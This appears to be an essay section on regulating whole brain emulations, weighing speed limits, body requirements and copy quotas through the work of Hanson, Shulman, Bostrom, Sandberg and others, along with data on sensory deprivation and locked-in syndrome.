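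We have no direct evidence of how a human personality would change over several centuries, because nobody has lived much past 120. The drift might slow with age, since adults generally change less than children. It might also never get very far if emulated people needed regular resets. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation, Emma, that a company builds from thousands of people's brain scans. Her hardware does not age, but her performance falls drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. This weakness is part of the fiction, not a finding, but no human brain has ever had to store several centuries of memories. If real emulated people had the same weakness, a person running at 1,000 times biological speed would reach the limit in about five weeks. Operators would have to keep resetting them to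 an earlier state, which would also undo the drift.

Values could shift across a whole population even if no individual changed much. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects competition to favour people willing to make short-lived copies of themselves. Such people might come to think that only the group of copies matters morally, not its members. Emulated people might also care less about preserving nature, since they could visit virtual parks and would not fear that its loss would kill them. Oesterheld cautions that such arguments should move estimates by a few percentage points at most. A speed limit would slow this selection in calendar time but would not stop it, because the selection works through decisions about whom to copy.

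The best reply to the argument from drift is that people who already live together disagree about religion, sex, war and the treatment of animals, and laws mostly regulate how they behave rather than require them to agree. This reply works for a good deal of disagreement, but less well when the person whose values have drifted is also powerful, or no longer sees any point in obeying the law. People also tend to approve of how their values have changed, but this is not very reassuring, because they judge the change by their new values.

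Bostrom and Shulman offer a more practical safeguard, though for deliberate changes to a mind rather than ordinary experience. An earlier saved state of the person would observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. A society could extend this to gradual drift by holding a review every ten subjective years, or about every four days at a ratio of 1,000. If the most recent saved state always did the review, each might approve a small change, and a hundred small changes could add up to a person whom the first would have rejected. The first saved state would therefore have to do every review. But a veto would undo years that somebody had lived, which seems a harsher restriction than a speed limit.

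A speed limit would not keep anyone's values fixed either. With good backups, an emulated person at a ratio of 1 could still live for 300 years. But they would live through the same 300 years as everyone else, with the same wars, inventions and arguments, and would have as much chance as anyone to change with the rest of society.

### Now that AI has advanced first

Hanson's forecast depends on the order in which technologies arrive. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when the first emulated people appeared, and estimated in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. AI has instead advanced far ahead of emulation. The experts whose forecasts appear in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulations, if ever made, would probably come in the distant future,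 after artificial general intelligence, or both. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) quotes Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey of brain emulation, who suggested the late 2040s for the first human emulation, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years. Bradley and Saad point out that AI may shorten the wait by automating parts of the research.

The 2026 post also estimates that holding all of a brain's connections in memory on current hardware would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use heavily, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour. The emulation could run at about five times human speed at most, because every chip has to finish each tenth-of-a-millisecond step of the model before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can take no more than 20 millionths of a second, and the neuron calculations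 alone take about 11. At ten times, the limit would be 10 millionths of a second, which is too short even for those calculations. Specialised hardware might do much better, but if this estimate held, the pace argument would give 4 upheavals in a lifetime, not 800.

The competition argument for a speed limit was that fast emulated people would take biological people's jobs, income and influence. With AI ahead of brain emulation, a limit on emulated people alone would do little to protect biological people, who would still have to compete with AI. The 2026 post estimates that the 20,000 or so chips needed for one emulated person could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and expects purpose-built AI to remain better value for almost any mental work. An emulated person running at biological speed would face the same competition as a biological person, with far higher living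 costs. A speed limit meant to prevent this competition would therefore have to apply to AI as well, and mainly to AI. Emulated people would then matter mainly as a way around the limit on AI. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban AI above a certain level after a series of catastrophes, and the company that builds Emma turns to brain emulation, which the ban does not cover. If a real ban on advanced AI held for long enough, fast emulated people could become the strongest competitors left, and the competition argument would apply to them again.

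The arguments about pace and security change similarly, because AI systems could cause upheavals and alarm rival states even if emulated people ran slowly. The argument from drift changes least, because it concerns whether emulated people and their neighbours can keep sharing a society. Dearnaley's argument also still applies, but Dearnaley had already concluded that people would need to solve AI alignment before they could upload anyone safely.

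AI's lead is also a reason against a limit. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon presented emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI. One version of this idea is to copy trusted people and run the copies fast enough to supervise AI systems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* rejects this as too slow and expensive, and adds that small errors in the model could leave the emulated person "effectively drunk or insane". Those are good reasons to doubt that it would work soon, but if it ever did, limiting emulated people to biological speed would forbid it unless the law exempted the supervisors.

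## Why might a society require emulated people to have a body?

An emulated person limited to biological speed might still have no face, no address and no way to touch anything. A strict body requirement would remedy this with a physical body, and a loose one with a virtual body that has human-like senses. Most writers on the subject ask what kind of body an emulated person would need or choose, so using their arguments to justify a law is an inference.

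### Would a mind break down without one?

Others shared Hanson's view that an emulation with no link to the world would go mad. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in their 2008 roadmap that an emulation needs "some way for the brain model to experience bodily interactions with an environment". The blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009) explains that this environment could be virtual. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, adds that a brain builds its model of the world from sensory information, so it could not work properly without any.

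Nobody has ever lived without a body, so the evidence comes from people who have lost part of what a body provides. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room. Frosted goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled touch, and a steady hum masked other sounds. The students could leave at any time, and few lasted more than two or three days. Many found it hard to think clearly, and some had vivid hallucinations. Boredom and confinement may have contributed, though, and many people enjoy an hour in a dark flotation tank. The experiments suggest that people need varied sensations, which a virtual world could supply.

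People with locked-in syndrome have the opposite problem, because they can sense the world but hardly act on it. The syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people clear-headed but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis. They rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before their illness. Forty-seven rated theirs zero or higher, with a median of +3, and the researchers classed them as happy. The other 18 had a median of −4. People who had been locked in for longer, had recovered some speech or were free of anxiety were more likely to be happy.

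These figures probably make the condition look better than it is. The 77 people who never replied may have been worse off, and those who did reply needed a helper to fill in the form. Over half of the 65 had recovered some speech, and 70 per cent could move a limb a little. Unhappy patients may also have died sooner, which would make long-term patients look happier even if nobody's mood had improved. Only about half of the happy group wanted resuscitation if their hearts stopped, but 4 of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

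Later research has similar findings and similar gaps. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that well-being was mostly reasonable and that communication aids improved it. But between 27 and 68 per cent of patients had thought about suicide or euthanasia. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 67 patients in 2007 and reached 39 of them again in 2013. Nearly three quarters of the 39 reported a stable or better quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Their level of disability in 2007 did not predict how they felt six years later. The study has no 2013 answers from the other 28.

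An emulated person with no body at all would have lost far more than any of these people.

| Person | Sight and hearing | Touch and pain | Movement | Signals from inside the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in the McGill experiments | Diffuse light and a steady hum | Dulled | Very little | Yes |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | Usually normal | Usually normal | Almost none | Yes |
| Person with a high spinal injury | Normal | Mostly in the head and neck | Mostly the head and neck | Some |
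| Emulated person with a detailed virtual body | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the programmers include them |
| Emulated person with no body | None | None | None | None |

People with locked-in syndrome still feel their bodies. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain. Their resilience therefore shows that people can live well while doing very little, but not that anyone could live well without sensing anything.

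Experiments suggest that an artificial body, even a virtual one, could feel like one's own if what a person sees matches what they feel. In 1998 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each volunteer's hand behind a screen and stroked it with a brush, while stroking a visible rubber hand in the same way. Volunteers came to feel the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and many felt that the hand was theirs. In 2010 Mel Slater's group used virtual reality to let men see through the eyes of a virtual girl. When another character slapped the girl, the men's heart rates changed more than those of men who had only watched her from the side. These illusions lasted minutes, and the volunteers still had their real bodies, so the experiments can't show what decades in a virtual body would be like.

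The argument from madness therefore supports the loose form at most, and it is a better reason to restrict operators than to restrict emulated people. Gizmodo points out that nothing guarantees an emulated person a body of their own. A law could fill that gap by forbidding anybody to run a person without senses. It could still let emulated people switch off their own bodies for an hour, just as people are allowed to use a flotation tank.

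### Does thought depend on a particular body?

Supporters of embodied cognition, a family of theories in philosophy and psychology, hold that thinking and feeling depend on the body as well as the brain. Fear, for example, comes with a racing heart and a rush of adrenaline, and sensing these changes may be part of fear itself.

The historian Michael Bess argues from this kind of view in *Appendix K*, an essay against the idea of moving a mind into a machine. He says the machine would have to reproduce hormones, pain, hunger, disease and lapses of memory, and the person would have to live among friends, enemies, moral codes and jealousies. In his view, anything less might produce some kind of consciousness, but not a recognisably human one, and the original person's selfhood would be lost.

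Zanichelli and colleagues give a more specific version of the argument. People's movements are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, and some of this tuning is in the spinal cord, which a model of the brain alone would leave out. A violinist who woke up in a standard body might have to learn to play again. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect temperament, so a person with the wrong chemistry might remember everything and still not feel like themselves.

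On the other side, Zanichelli and colleagues note that people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through artificial cochleas without becoming somebody else. Memories and settled traits seem to be in the brain, and an emulated brain that can learn could adapt to a new body, much as patients do in rehabilitation. They leave the question open. The two sides may be partly compatible, since an emulated person could remain the same person after a bad change of body and still have good reason to want a better one.

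None of this favours a physical body over a simulated one. Simulated adrenaline can act on simulated neurons, and a simulated stomach can make an emulated person hungry. A robot with cameras and motors would satisfy the strict form of the requirement but have none of the things on Bess's list, except perhaps a few human limitations. Some philosophers go further than Bess and hold that only a living organism, which has to keep itself alive, can have a mind. If they are right, an emulation has no experiences, whether its body is simulated or robotic.

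A society might want its members to feel pain and tiredness because people who share these feelings may find it easier to sympathise with one another. But emulated people can also feel pain in a virtual body, so this reason alone would not justify requiring a physical one. A legislature would also have to explain why emulated people must endure pain to encourage sympathy when biological people may take painkillers.

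### One face and one address

Biological people are in one place at a time, and the law relies on this. Police arrest people where they find them, courts have power over a territory, and officials check faces at borders. An emulated person might run in a Norwegian data centre, work through a robot in Kenya and spend the evenings in a virtual town with friends from many countries. If they committed fraud, three or four countries might reasonably claim the case, or none might be willing to take it.

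A physical body would give an emulated person a single location only if the computer running them were inside it. Someone who operated a robot from a data centre would have at least two locations. A strict requirement would therefore have to specify that the computer be inside the body. Inspectors could check this fairly easily by talking to the person in a room that blocks radio signals. A remotely operated body might keep its balance there, but it couldn't converse sensibly.

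Requiring an emulated person to have a body would not tie them to one country, even if the computer running them had to be inside the body's skull. Hanson pointed out that emulated people could travel as data over ordinary communication lines and wake up in a new brain and body. Someone under investigation in Nairobi could send a saved state to Oslo and leave their old robot body behind, empty, for the police to find. To prevent this, the law would have to control the transfer of saved states, and a government that could do that would already know a good deal about where people were.

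Faces would work even less well. A factory can make the same face a thousand times, and emulated people could swap bodies, so an official would have to identify them by checking a body's serial number against a register of who was using it. Hanson also expected emulated people to have more conscious control over their expressions, so biological people would lose some of the small signs they use to detect lies.

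A register could cover people with virtual bodies too. Each emulated person might prove who they were with a secret cryptographic key. If the key were part of the brain model, copying the person would copy the key, so the key would have to be stored in a chip that nobody could duplicate. Identification may therefore require one physical object per person, but it could be as small as a fingernail. The law could place each person under the jurisdiction where their computer runs, or under a country of registration, which is how it treats ships. Shipowners often register in countries with lax rules, and emulated people might do the same, so states would need to agree on minimum standards.

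*3. Uploading* already relies on records of this kind. Dearnaley would give each original biological individual one vote and one set of rights, to be divided among any copies. Officials would need to know which original each copy descended from, and they could not tell that by looking at its body.

### A guarded skull

Emulated people have their own reason to want a physical body, because it could protect them from theft. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of somebody might make millions of copies and force them to work as slaves in hidden places, and that torture would leave no marks on them. Emulated people might therefore prefer bodies with "skulls" that destroy their contents on command or when somebody breaks in.

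The self-destructing skull would protect the person from being copied, but not from dying. Anyone who wanted to survive the self-destruction would need a saved state elsewhere, which thieves could target instead, so the person would be only as safe from copying as their least protected backup. A person on the street is also easier to seize than a computer in a locked, guarded room. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that erase them when somebody tampers with the casing, and a data centre could protect an emulated person's hardware the same way without giving them a body.

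It also matters who can send the command. If the government can, an official could use it to kill any citizen. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, treats their vulnerability as mainly a matter of institutional design. That seems right here, since a well-guarded skull does little to protect someone whose government, employer or manufacturer can send the command. Emulated people would need legal protection against being stolen or edited with or without a body.

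### A price on each new person

A body requirement would also make each new person more expensive. Hanson supposed that an emulated contract lawyer might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to repay a loan for a new brain and body and still find life worth living. Others would reason the same way, and copying would continue until wages fell to about the lowest level that any such lawyer would accept. A more expensive body would raise that level.

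If a physical body cost $50,000 and lasted ten years, and a copy could borrow the money at 5 per cent, repayments would come to about $6,500 a year. The copy would have to earn that much more to be worth making. This would make no practical difference on current hardware, where one estimate puts the computing at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At that rate, $50,000 would run a person for about 40 minutes to two and a half hours. If computing fell to $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year, a body would raise the annual cost of running a person by about three quarters.

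Requiring a body would give manufacturers a strong incentive to make bodies cheaper. They could also make them smaller, down to Hanson's few millimetres, unless the law set a minimum size. A virtual body would cost too little to have much effect. If the purpose is to slow population growth, a yearly fee of $6,500 for each running copy, much like the tax that Hanson preferred to a ban, would be less wasteful than requiring a body. It would discourage copying just as much and would not fall whenever robots got cheaper.

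### The right to choose a shape

The main objection in principle to requiring a body comes from Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), first given as a talk in 2001. Sandberg starts from a right to live and a right to seek happiness. Both require freedom to act, which people lack if somebody else controls their bodies, so Sandberg argues that people have a right to their own bodies. Because someone's happiness may depend on having a different body, people also have a right to change theirs. This is a negative right, which means that nobody may force or prevent a change, but nobody has to help with one or pay for it.

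Sandberg's argument covers the brain as well as the body, because preventing changes to the brain prevents some thoughts. He was writing about biological people, but the argument would apply more strongly to emulated people, whose bodies and minds might both be software. The strict form of the requirement would force someone content in a virtual body to take a physical one, and forbid someone in a human-like body from exchanging it for a dolphin's.

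Sandberg also warns that a mistaken government policy harms everyone under it, while a mistaken choice about one's own body usually harms one person. Since nobody knows which bodies would suit emulated people, this is a good reason to let them try several. Sandberg's *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* describes two biological people who have already tried small additions. Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and learned to feel live electric cables, and the colour-blind artist Neil Harbisson hears colours through an antenna fixed to his skull. Both kept the rest of an ordinary human body, so their cases show that a human brain can use unfamiliar senses, but not that it can do without the familiar ones.

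Sandberg supports morphological freedom, but in the later chapter he says that other moral duties restrict it. He also discusses the philosopher Patrick Hopkins's account of what might justify such a right. If the right rests on a person's interests, it does not cover changes that defeat those interests, and if it rests on autonomy, it does not cover changes that destroy the ability to choose. On either account, nobody has a right to a bodiless existence that would drive them mad, but they may well have a right to a strange body in which they stay sane. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that complete freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations. Emulated people would have no genes to pass on, but their copies would inherit any changes to the brain model.

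A defender of the strict form can reply that public safety is one of those other duties. This reply is fair when the body itself is dangerous, such as a four-tonne body in a crowded street. It is much weaker when the body only helps officials identify someone, because a register would do that and still let people choose their shape.

### Disability and virtual lives

Sandberg imagines an official who wants to save money by curing disabled people whether or not they want it. Some would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and identities around their bodies and would see compulsion as an attack on their dignity. A ban on forced treatment would not fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible and wasteful. A law that made a standard body a condition of belonging to society would put emulated people in a similar position, and would also insult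 disabled people.

The comparison is imperfect, because disabled people rarely chose their condition and each of them still has one location and one face. It therefore doesn't answer people who want to require bodies to help with policing. It is a stronger objection to requiring a body for an emulated person's own good. Yoshiki and colleagues found that carers and health professionals tend to rate the psychological well-being of locked-in patients lower than the patients do. Legislators with ordinary bodies could easily make the same mistake about people with virtual ones. However, the unhappy patients surveyed by Bruno and colleagues were more often dissatisfied with their mobility and recreation than the happy ones, which is a reason to offer a physical body to every emulated person who wants one.

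Many emulated people would have little use for a body. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a digital person who works in a virtual office, answering emails and writing memos for a company in the physical world. The same person could pilot a robot when a job required it. Requiring them to own a full-time physical body would be expensive and would expose them to some risk of physical accidents. If biological colleagues wanted to meet in person, an employer could rent a body for the day, although sharing rented bodies would break a rule of one body each.

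Some people will feel that a virtual life is worth less because it is not real. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this worry famous with the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. But the friends in a shared virtual town could be real people, and a novel or proof written there would be a real novel or proof. A virtual world could also remove disease, material poverty and violence, as Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* points out.

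A better reason for concern, given in the same essay, is that whoever controls the environment could have frightening control over the people in it. An operator could hide a news report, fake a conversation with a friend or remove the door from a room. A physical body would make this harder, because its owner could walk to a neighbour's house and ask. Such manipulation would still be possible, since the signals from the robot's eyes also pass through software that somebody might alter. An emulated person in either kind of body would need a way to contact outsiders without the operator being able to intercept the messages, and the right to move to another operator.

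### What a physical body is needed for

| Purpose | What would serve it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the person sane | A virtual body with rich senses, and company |
| Preserving skills and temperament | A detailed model of the original's body, including its hormones |
| Knowing who somebody is | A register and a chip that nobody can copy |
| Deciding which country's law applies | A registered location for the computer |
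| Preventing theft | Tamper-resistant hardware, which need not be in a skull |
| Slowing the growth of the population | A fee or a limit on copies |
| Doing physical work and meeting biological people in person | A physical body, which the person could own, rent or operate remotely |

Only the last purpose needs a physical body, and it doesn't have to be the same body all the time. The loose form of the requirement has better support, though mainly as a duty operators would owe to the emulated people they run.

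The strict form might still appeal to a government that did not trust data centres to report who was running in them, because its inspectors could see and count bodies. But the count would include only people who had obeyed the law, since someone secretly running an illegal copy would not give it a body.

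## Would a speed limit achieve anything if emulated people can be copied?

A company that is not allowed to run its best engineer at 1,000 times biological speed could instead run a thousand copies of that engineer at biological speed. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, this would take about the same hardware and money. Either way, the company gets a thousand subjective years per calendar year, or two million hours of engineering at 2,000 working hours a year. A speed limit alone would therefore hardly change how much work the company could buy, though it could greatly delay the result.

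### One fast engineer or a thousand copies

The copies would cost a little more, because each needs enough memory to store a whole brain, while the fast engineer needs only enough for one. If memory made up a tenth of the cost of running one person at biological speed, a thousand copies would cost about 11 per cent more than one engineer running 1,000 times faster.

The difference in finishing time can be much larger. If a project would take one engineer ten years at biological speed and every step depends on the one before, an engineer running 1,000 times faster finishes it in 3.65 days. A thousand copies at biological speed still need ten years, because only one of them can work at a time.

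Most projects can be partly divided. Programmers estimate the gain from extra processors with Amdahl's law, and the same formula works for people:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here *s* is the share of the work that cannot be divided and *n* is the number of workers. If *s* is a tenth and *n* is 1,000, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Another million copies would barely help, because the indivisible tenth would still take a year.

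| Share of the work that cannot be divided | Speed-up from 1,000 copies | Time they need for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 3.65 days |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 7.3 days |
| 1% | 91 times | 40 days |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| All | None | 10 years |

The fast engineer would take 3.65 days in every row, not counting time spent waiting for the physical world. The formula also overstates how fast the copies would work, because it leaves out the time they would spend explaining things to one another. Copies of one person would probably spend less time on this than strangers would, at least until their work diverged. A speed limit would therefore greatly slow work on a long proof or on software whose parts depend closely on one another, but would hardly affect a business that reviews contracts.

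Conversely, if a society limited copies but not speed, the company could run its one permitted engineer 1,000 times faster and get the same two million hours.

On current hardware, copying would matter more than speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* put the maximum speed at about five times human speed. Even without a speed limit, a company that could afford a thousand subjective years of emulation per calendar year would have to run at least 200 copies. Limiting them to human speed would raise that number to 1,000.

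### Copying and wages

In Hanson's 1994 article, copies of a contract lawyer drive down wages. Hanson assumes that the lawyer is indifferent to whether more people like her exist, so she doesn't have to be greedy or enjoy her own company. The copy starts without the lawyer's spouse, possessions or job, all of which the lawyer keeps.

Suppose that computing costs $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year, and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. One emulated lawyer would find life worth living on $12,000, and copies of her keep entering the market as long as the work pays more than that. Other lawyers may want $50,000, but clients have no reason to pay it. By the time pay has fallen to $12,000, there are more contract lawyers than before, but most of the original ones have lost their work and copies of her make up a large share of the profession.

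A speed limit would not stop this. Hanson specifies in a footnote that these wages are per piece of work, not per hour. If a fast lawyer's computing costs as much per contract as a slow lawyer's, the lowest price each can accept is about the same. A limit on copies alone would not protect wages either, because a few competing lawyers running at 1,000 times biological speed could do the work of several thousand.

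The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan calls this model a "colossal failure" for biological people but thinks it fits minds that can be copied like software. The difference is that a child needs about two decades of care and schooling before starting work, during which the economy can grow, while a copy can start as soon as there is a computer to run it.

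The weakest assumption behind Hanson's conclusion is now that employers would want emulated workers at all. Hanson expected many of the 1994 predictions to stop holding once AI could do the same work at a competitive hardware cost. AI is so far ahead of emulation that the price of drafting a contract could fall well below what even the most willing emulated lawyer needs to pay for computing. Nobody would then lend money to a copy who planned to live on wages, and people would make copies mainly because they wanted them and could afford them.

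Hanson also assumes that there are too many willing lawyers for them to conspire to keep prices up. This might not hold for rare skills. If only one person's copies could do a certain job, they could agree to limit their numbers and charge high prices, as a software company charges far more for a program than another download costs. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise their decisions for this reason. The high prices would last until a rival family had trained for the job, which might not take long if the profits were large enough.

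Finally, the argument is strongest where identical workers are an advantage. A client may like having the same reliable person as every lawyer in a firm, but a research laboratory gains less from its thousandth copy of one scientist, who is likely to miss whatever the other 999 missed. Hanson also thought that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulated people would lack good bodies.

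### Whose values would spread?

Copying could change which values are common within a couple of years. Imagine 1,000 emulated people, of whom 999 refuse to make copies. The other one makes a copy every month, and so does each copy. After ten months, that person and the copies number 1,024 and form a small majority. After 20 months, they number about a million and make up 99.9 per cent of the population. This could happen at biological speed if factories could double the hardware every month.

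Hanson expected selection of this kind to become a powerful force in history again, because a copy inherits all of the original's outlook, while a child inherits only some of its parents'. Lenders would speed up selection by looking for capable people with unusual and flexible values, who would be the most likely to repay.

The people who spread would be willing to work hard for little pay and to take risks. Many would regard losing a copy much as other people regard forgetting a drunken party. They would rarely want children, because a child takes decades to train and an adult copy can work at once. People who made copies simply because they loved doing so would run out of money. In the long run, Hanson thought, selection would favour people who gave up any comfort that didn't make them more productive.

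Caplan draws a harsher conclusion in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He argues that if employers can choose from all of humanity, they will choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Most of Hanson's detailed predictions would then fail, because they assume that emulated people behave much as people do now. This is a strong objection to the predictions, but it also strengthens the worry about selection.

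Hanson warned in a 1994 article that somebody might try to change values even faster, with the equivalent of drugs or even torture. He suspected that this would be unnecessary, because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough to meet the demand. He also thought that somebody with a million copies would try harder to differ from the others, including in their values, so selection would have plenty of variation to act on and values might evolve very fast. As evidence, he said that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart. However, the Minnesota study of separated twins found the two groups about equally alike in personality, so this is weak support for his point about copies.

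If people like this took over, they would have agreed to everything, but writers disagree about whether that would make the outcome acceptable. Hanson argued that if they prefer many poorer copies to one richer person, low wages are not bad from their point of view. Bostrom and Shulman think consent is not a reliable safeguard. If one unusually compliant person can meet the whole demand for compliance, that person's copies could form an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their conditions.

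Caplan also expects emulated people to be enslaved, because biological people would at first decide, out of self-interest, whose brains to copy and in what circumstances the copies woke up. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. This gives the people doing the first scans a reason to behave well, or at least to seem to. The ten-thousandth copy is less protected, because its treatment no longer affects whether the original volunteers.

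### Families that act as one

Shulman argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as worker bees do for their hive.

A superorganism could get far more work out of the same hardware, because its members would accept treatment that ordinary people would try to escape. People do their best work for only part of the day, because they get tired, bored or distracted. The group could save a member's state on an unusually good morning, load it whenever a short task came in, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest.

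Deletion would also keep the group loyal. Its managers could thoroughly test one saved state and then run only fresh copies of it, deleting each one before it had time to change its mind. The copies would share the same aims, so they could trust one another without contracts or courts.

Some people might agree to this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey asked about a later copy, whereas a superorganism's members would have to die for copies that already exist beside them. But a soldier may die for comrades without thinking he survives in them. Very few such people would be needed, because where wages barely cover the cost of computing, a small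 advantage would let their copies outbid everyone else for hardware.

In Shulman's most alarming example, two countries can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's people. Self-interested people would find that a terrible risk, but to a country of superorganisms it might be little worse than the deletions of an ordinary week. The survivors would need about 3.3 doublings to replace the dead, which would take less than four months if hardware doubled monthly. Shulman also doubts that national laws could prevent superorganisms, because a country that banned them could quickly fall behind one that did not.

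Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that copies with the same training would find it easier to cooperate, but not that this would lead to groups the size of a civilisation. Strongly shared values are common in teams and firms but rare in nations. As the parts of a large group adapt to different jobs, their values drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference takes a lot of work. Resetting everybody to one saved state would prevent the drift, but it would also discard what each copy had learned, and copies of a single mind that is fairly good at every job would lose to specialists.

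Hanson adds that property and contracts would provide most of the same gains, even if copies aren't devoted to anybody. Before being copied, a person can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computing.

Hanson's argument about size is stronger than Shulman's. Shulman allows a group to save new states after its members have learned something, but a group with ten thousand specialised states no longer consists of one mind whose loyalties its managers have tested. Hanson's reply is still less reassuring than it looks, because his contracts also end in deletion, and he accepts that there would be some selection for people who take this calmly. A million copies with one purpose could also frighten their neighbours without governing a country.

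Copies would also be hard to deter. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment means little to people willing to die for a group, and suggest penalties aimed at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. In 1994 Hanson mentioned holding every copy responsible for what any of them did. If the punishment were a fine, the copies could insure themselves against one another's offences.

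Superorganisms wouldn't need to run fast. A copy that works for an hour at biological speed and then disappears complies with any speed limit.

### Limiting the number of copies

Biological people may have as many children as they like, so a limit on copying emulated people might look like prejudice. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) propose testing such a limit by asking whether we would accept it for biological people who had the same ability. They imagine people who can put garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Any society with a welfare system would have to restrict this, or a few irresponsible people could bankrupt it. If that restriction would be acceptable, a similar one may be acceptable for emulated people. They apply the same reasoning to votes, which people who could duplicate themselves might have to share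 with their duplicates.

The test answers the charge of prejudice well because it permits different rules only where abilities differ, but it doesn't justify every limit. The reactor is a problem because its owners create children they cannot support. Someone who can provide for one copy is more like an ordinary parent, and few people would forbid such a parent to have a child.

Shulman and Bostrom mention a bond that parents would have to post before creating a child, large enough to meet the child's needs. For emulated people, the amount would depend on the price of computing. At $1 an hour, a fund that earned 5 per cent a year would need about $175,000 to run one copy at biological speed indefinitely. At one cent an hour, it would need $1,750. A bond would ensure that each copy was supported, but it would not keep the number of copies low once computing was cheap.

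A bond might not raise wages much either. Suppose an investor puts up the $175,000 and wants the usual 5 per cent. The fund's income pays for the copy's computing, so the copy has to pay the investor $8,760 a year out of its wages, the same amount the computing would have cost without a bond. The law could prevent this by making the bond an endowment that the copy owns free of debt. Investors would then have little reason to fund copies, but rich people could still make them. With their living costs covered, those copies could afford to work for very little.

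A quota could limit numbers more directly, but the law would have to specify what the quota counts. If everybody could make one copy a year, and every copy had the same right, the population would double annually and be 1,024 times as large after ten years. The quota would therefore have to cover all the copies descended from one original. Merging would make these harder to count. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on what political philosophy would have to change to include artificial persons, finds no clear answer to how many persons there are in a system that can copy itself and merge at will. Officials could avoid the question by counting running instances. But a group with a quota of ten instances could replace all of them every hour and go through 87,600 short lives a year, so the law would also need a rule about deletion.

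The government could instead issue a fixed number of permits. If owners could sell their permits, the people willing to work hardest for the least pay would probably buy most of them, and their values would still spread. A quota on copies of each original person would prevent that, but would let the total grow as more biological people had their brains scanned. Hanson described a similar choice in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes. He said that to keep emulated people's wages far above the cost of creating them, a government would have to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. To avoid selection as well, it would have to severely limit the number of copies of each person.

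Hanson counted those missing lives as a loss, because he thinks it good to create people whose lives are worth living. Hughes replied that only people who exist have rights and that controls on copying would make perfect sense. He also wanted labour laws to change which people did well, such as a 50-hour limit on the working week and a requirement that every emulated person use at least 30 per cent of their computing for unpaid personal enrichment. Such laws would reduce the advantage of working without rest, but selection would continue because people who liked being copied would still spread.

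Any rule that keeps wages above the cost of computing creates a reason to break it. In Hanson's example, running a person costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. An employer who needs 10,000 workers can hire them for $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies are unlikely to complain. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level, and both men agreed that such regulation would require some form of global government.

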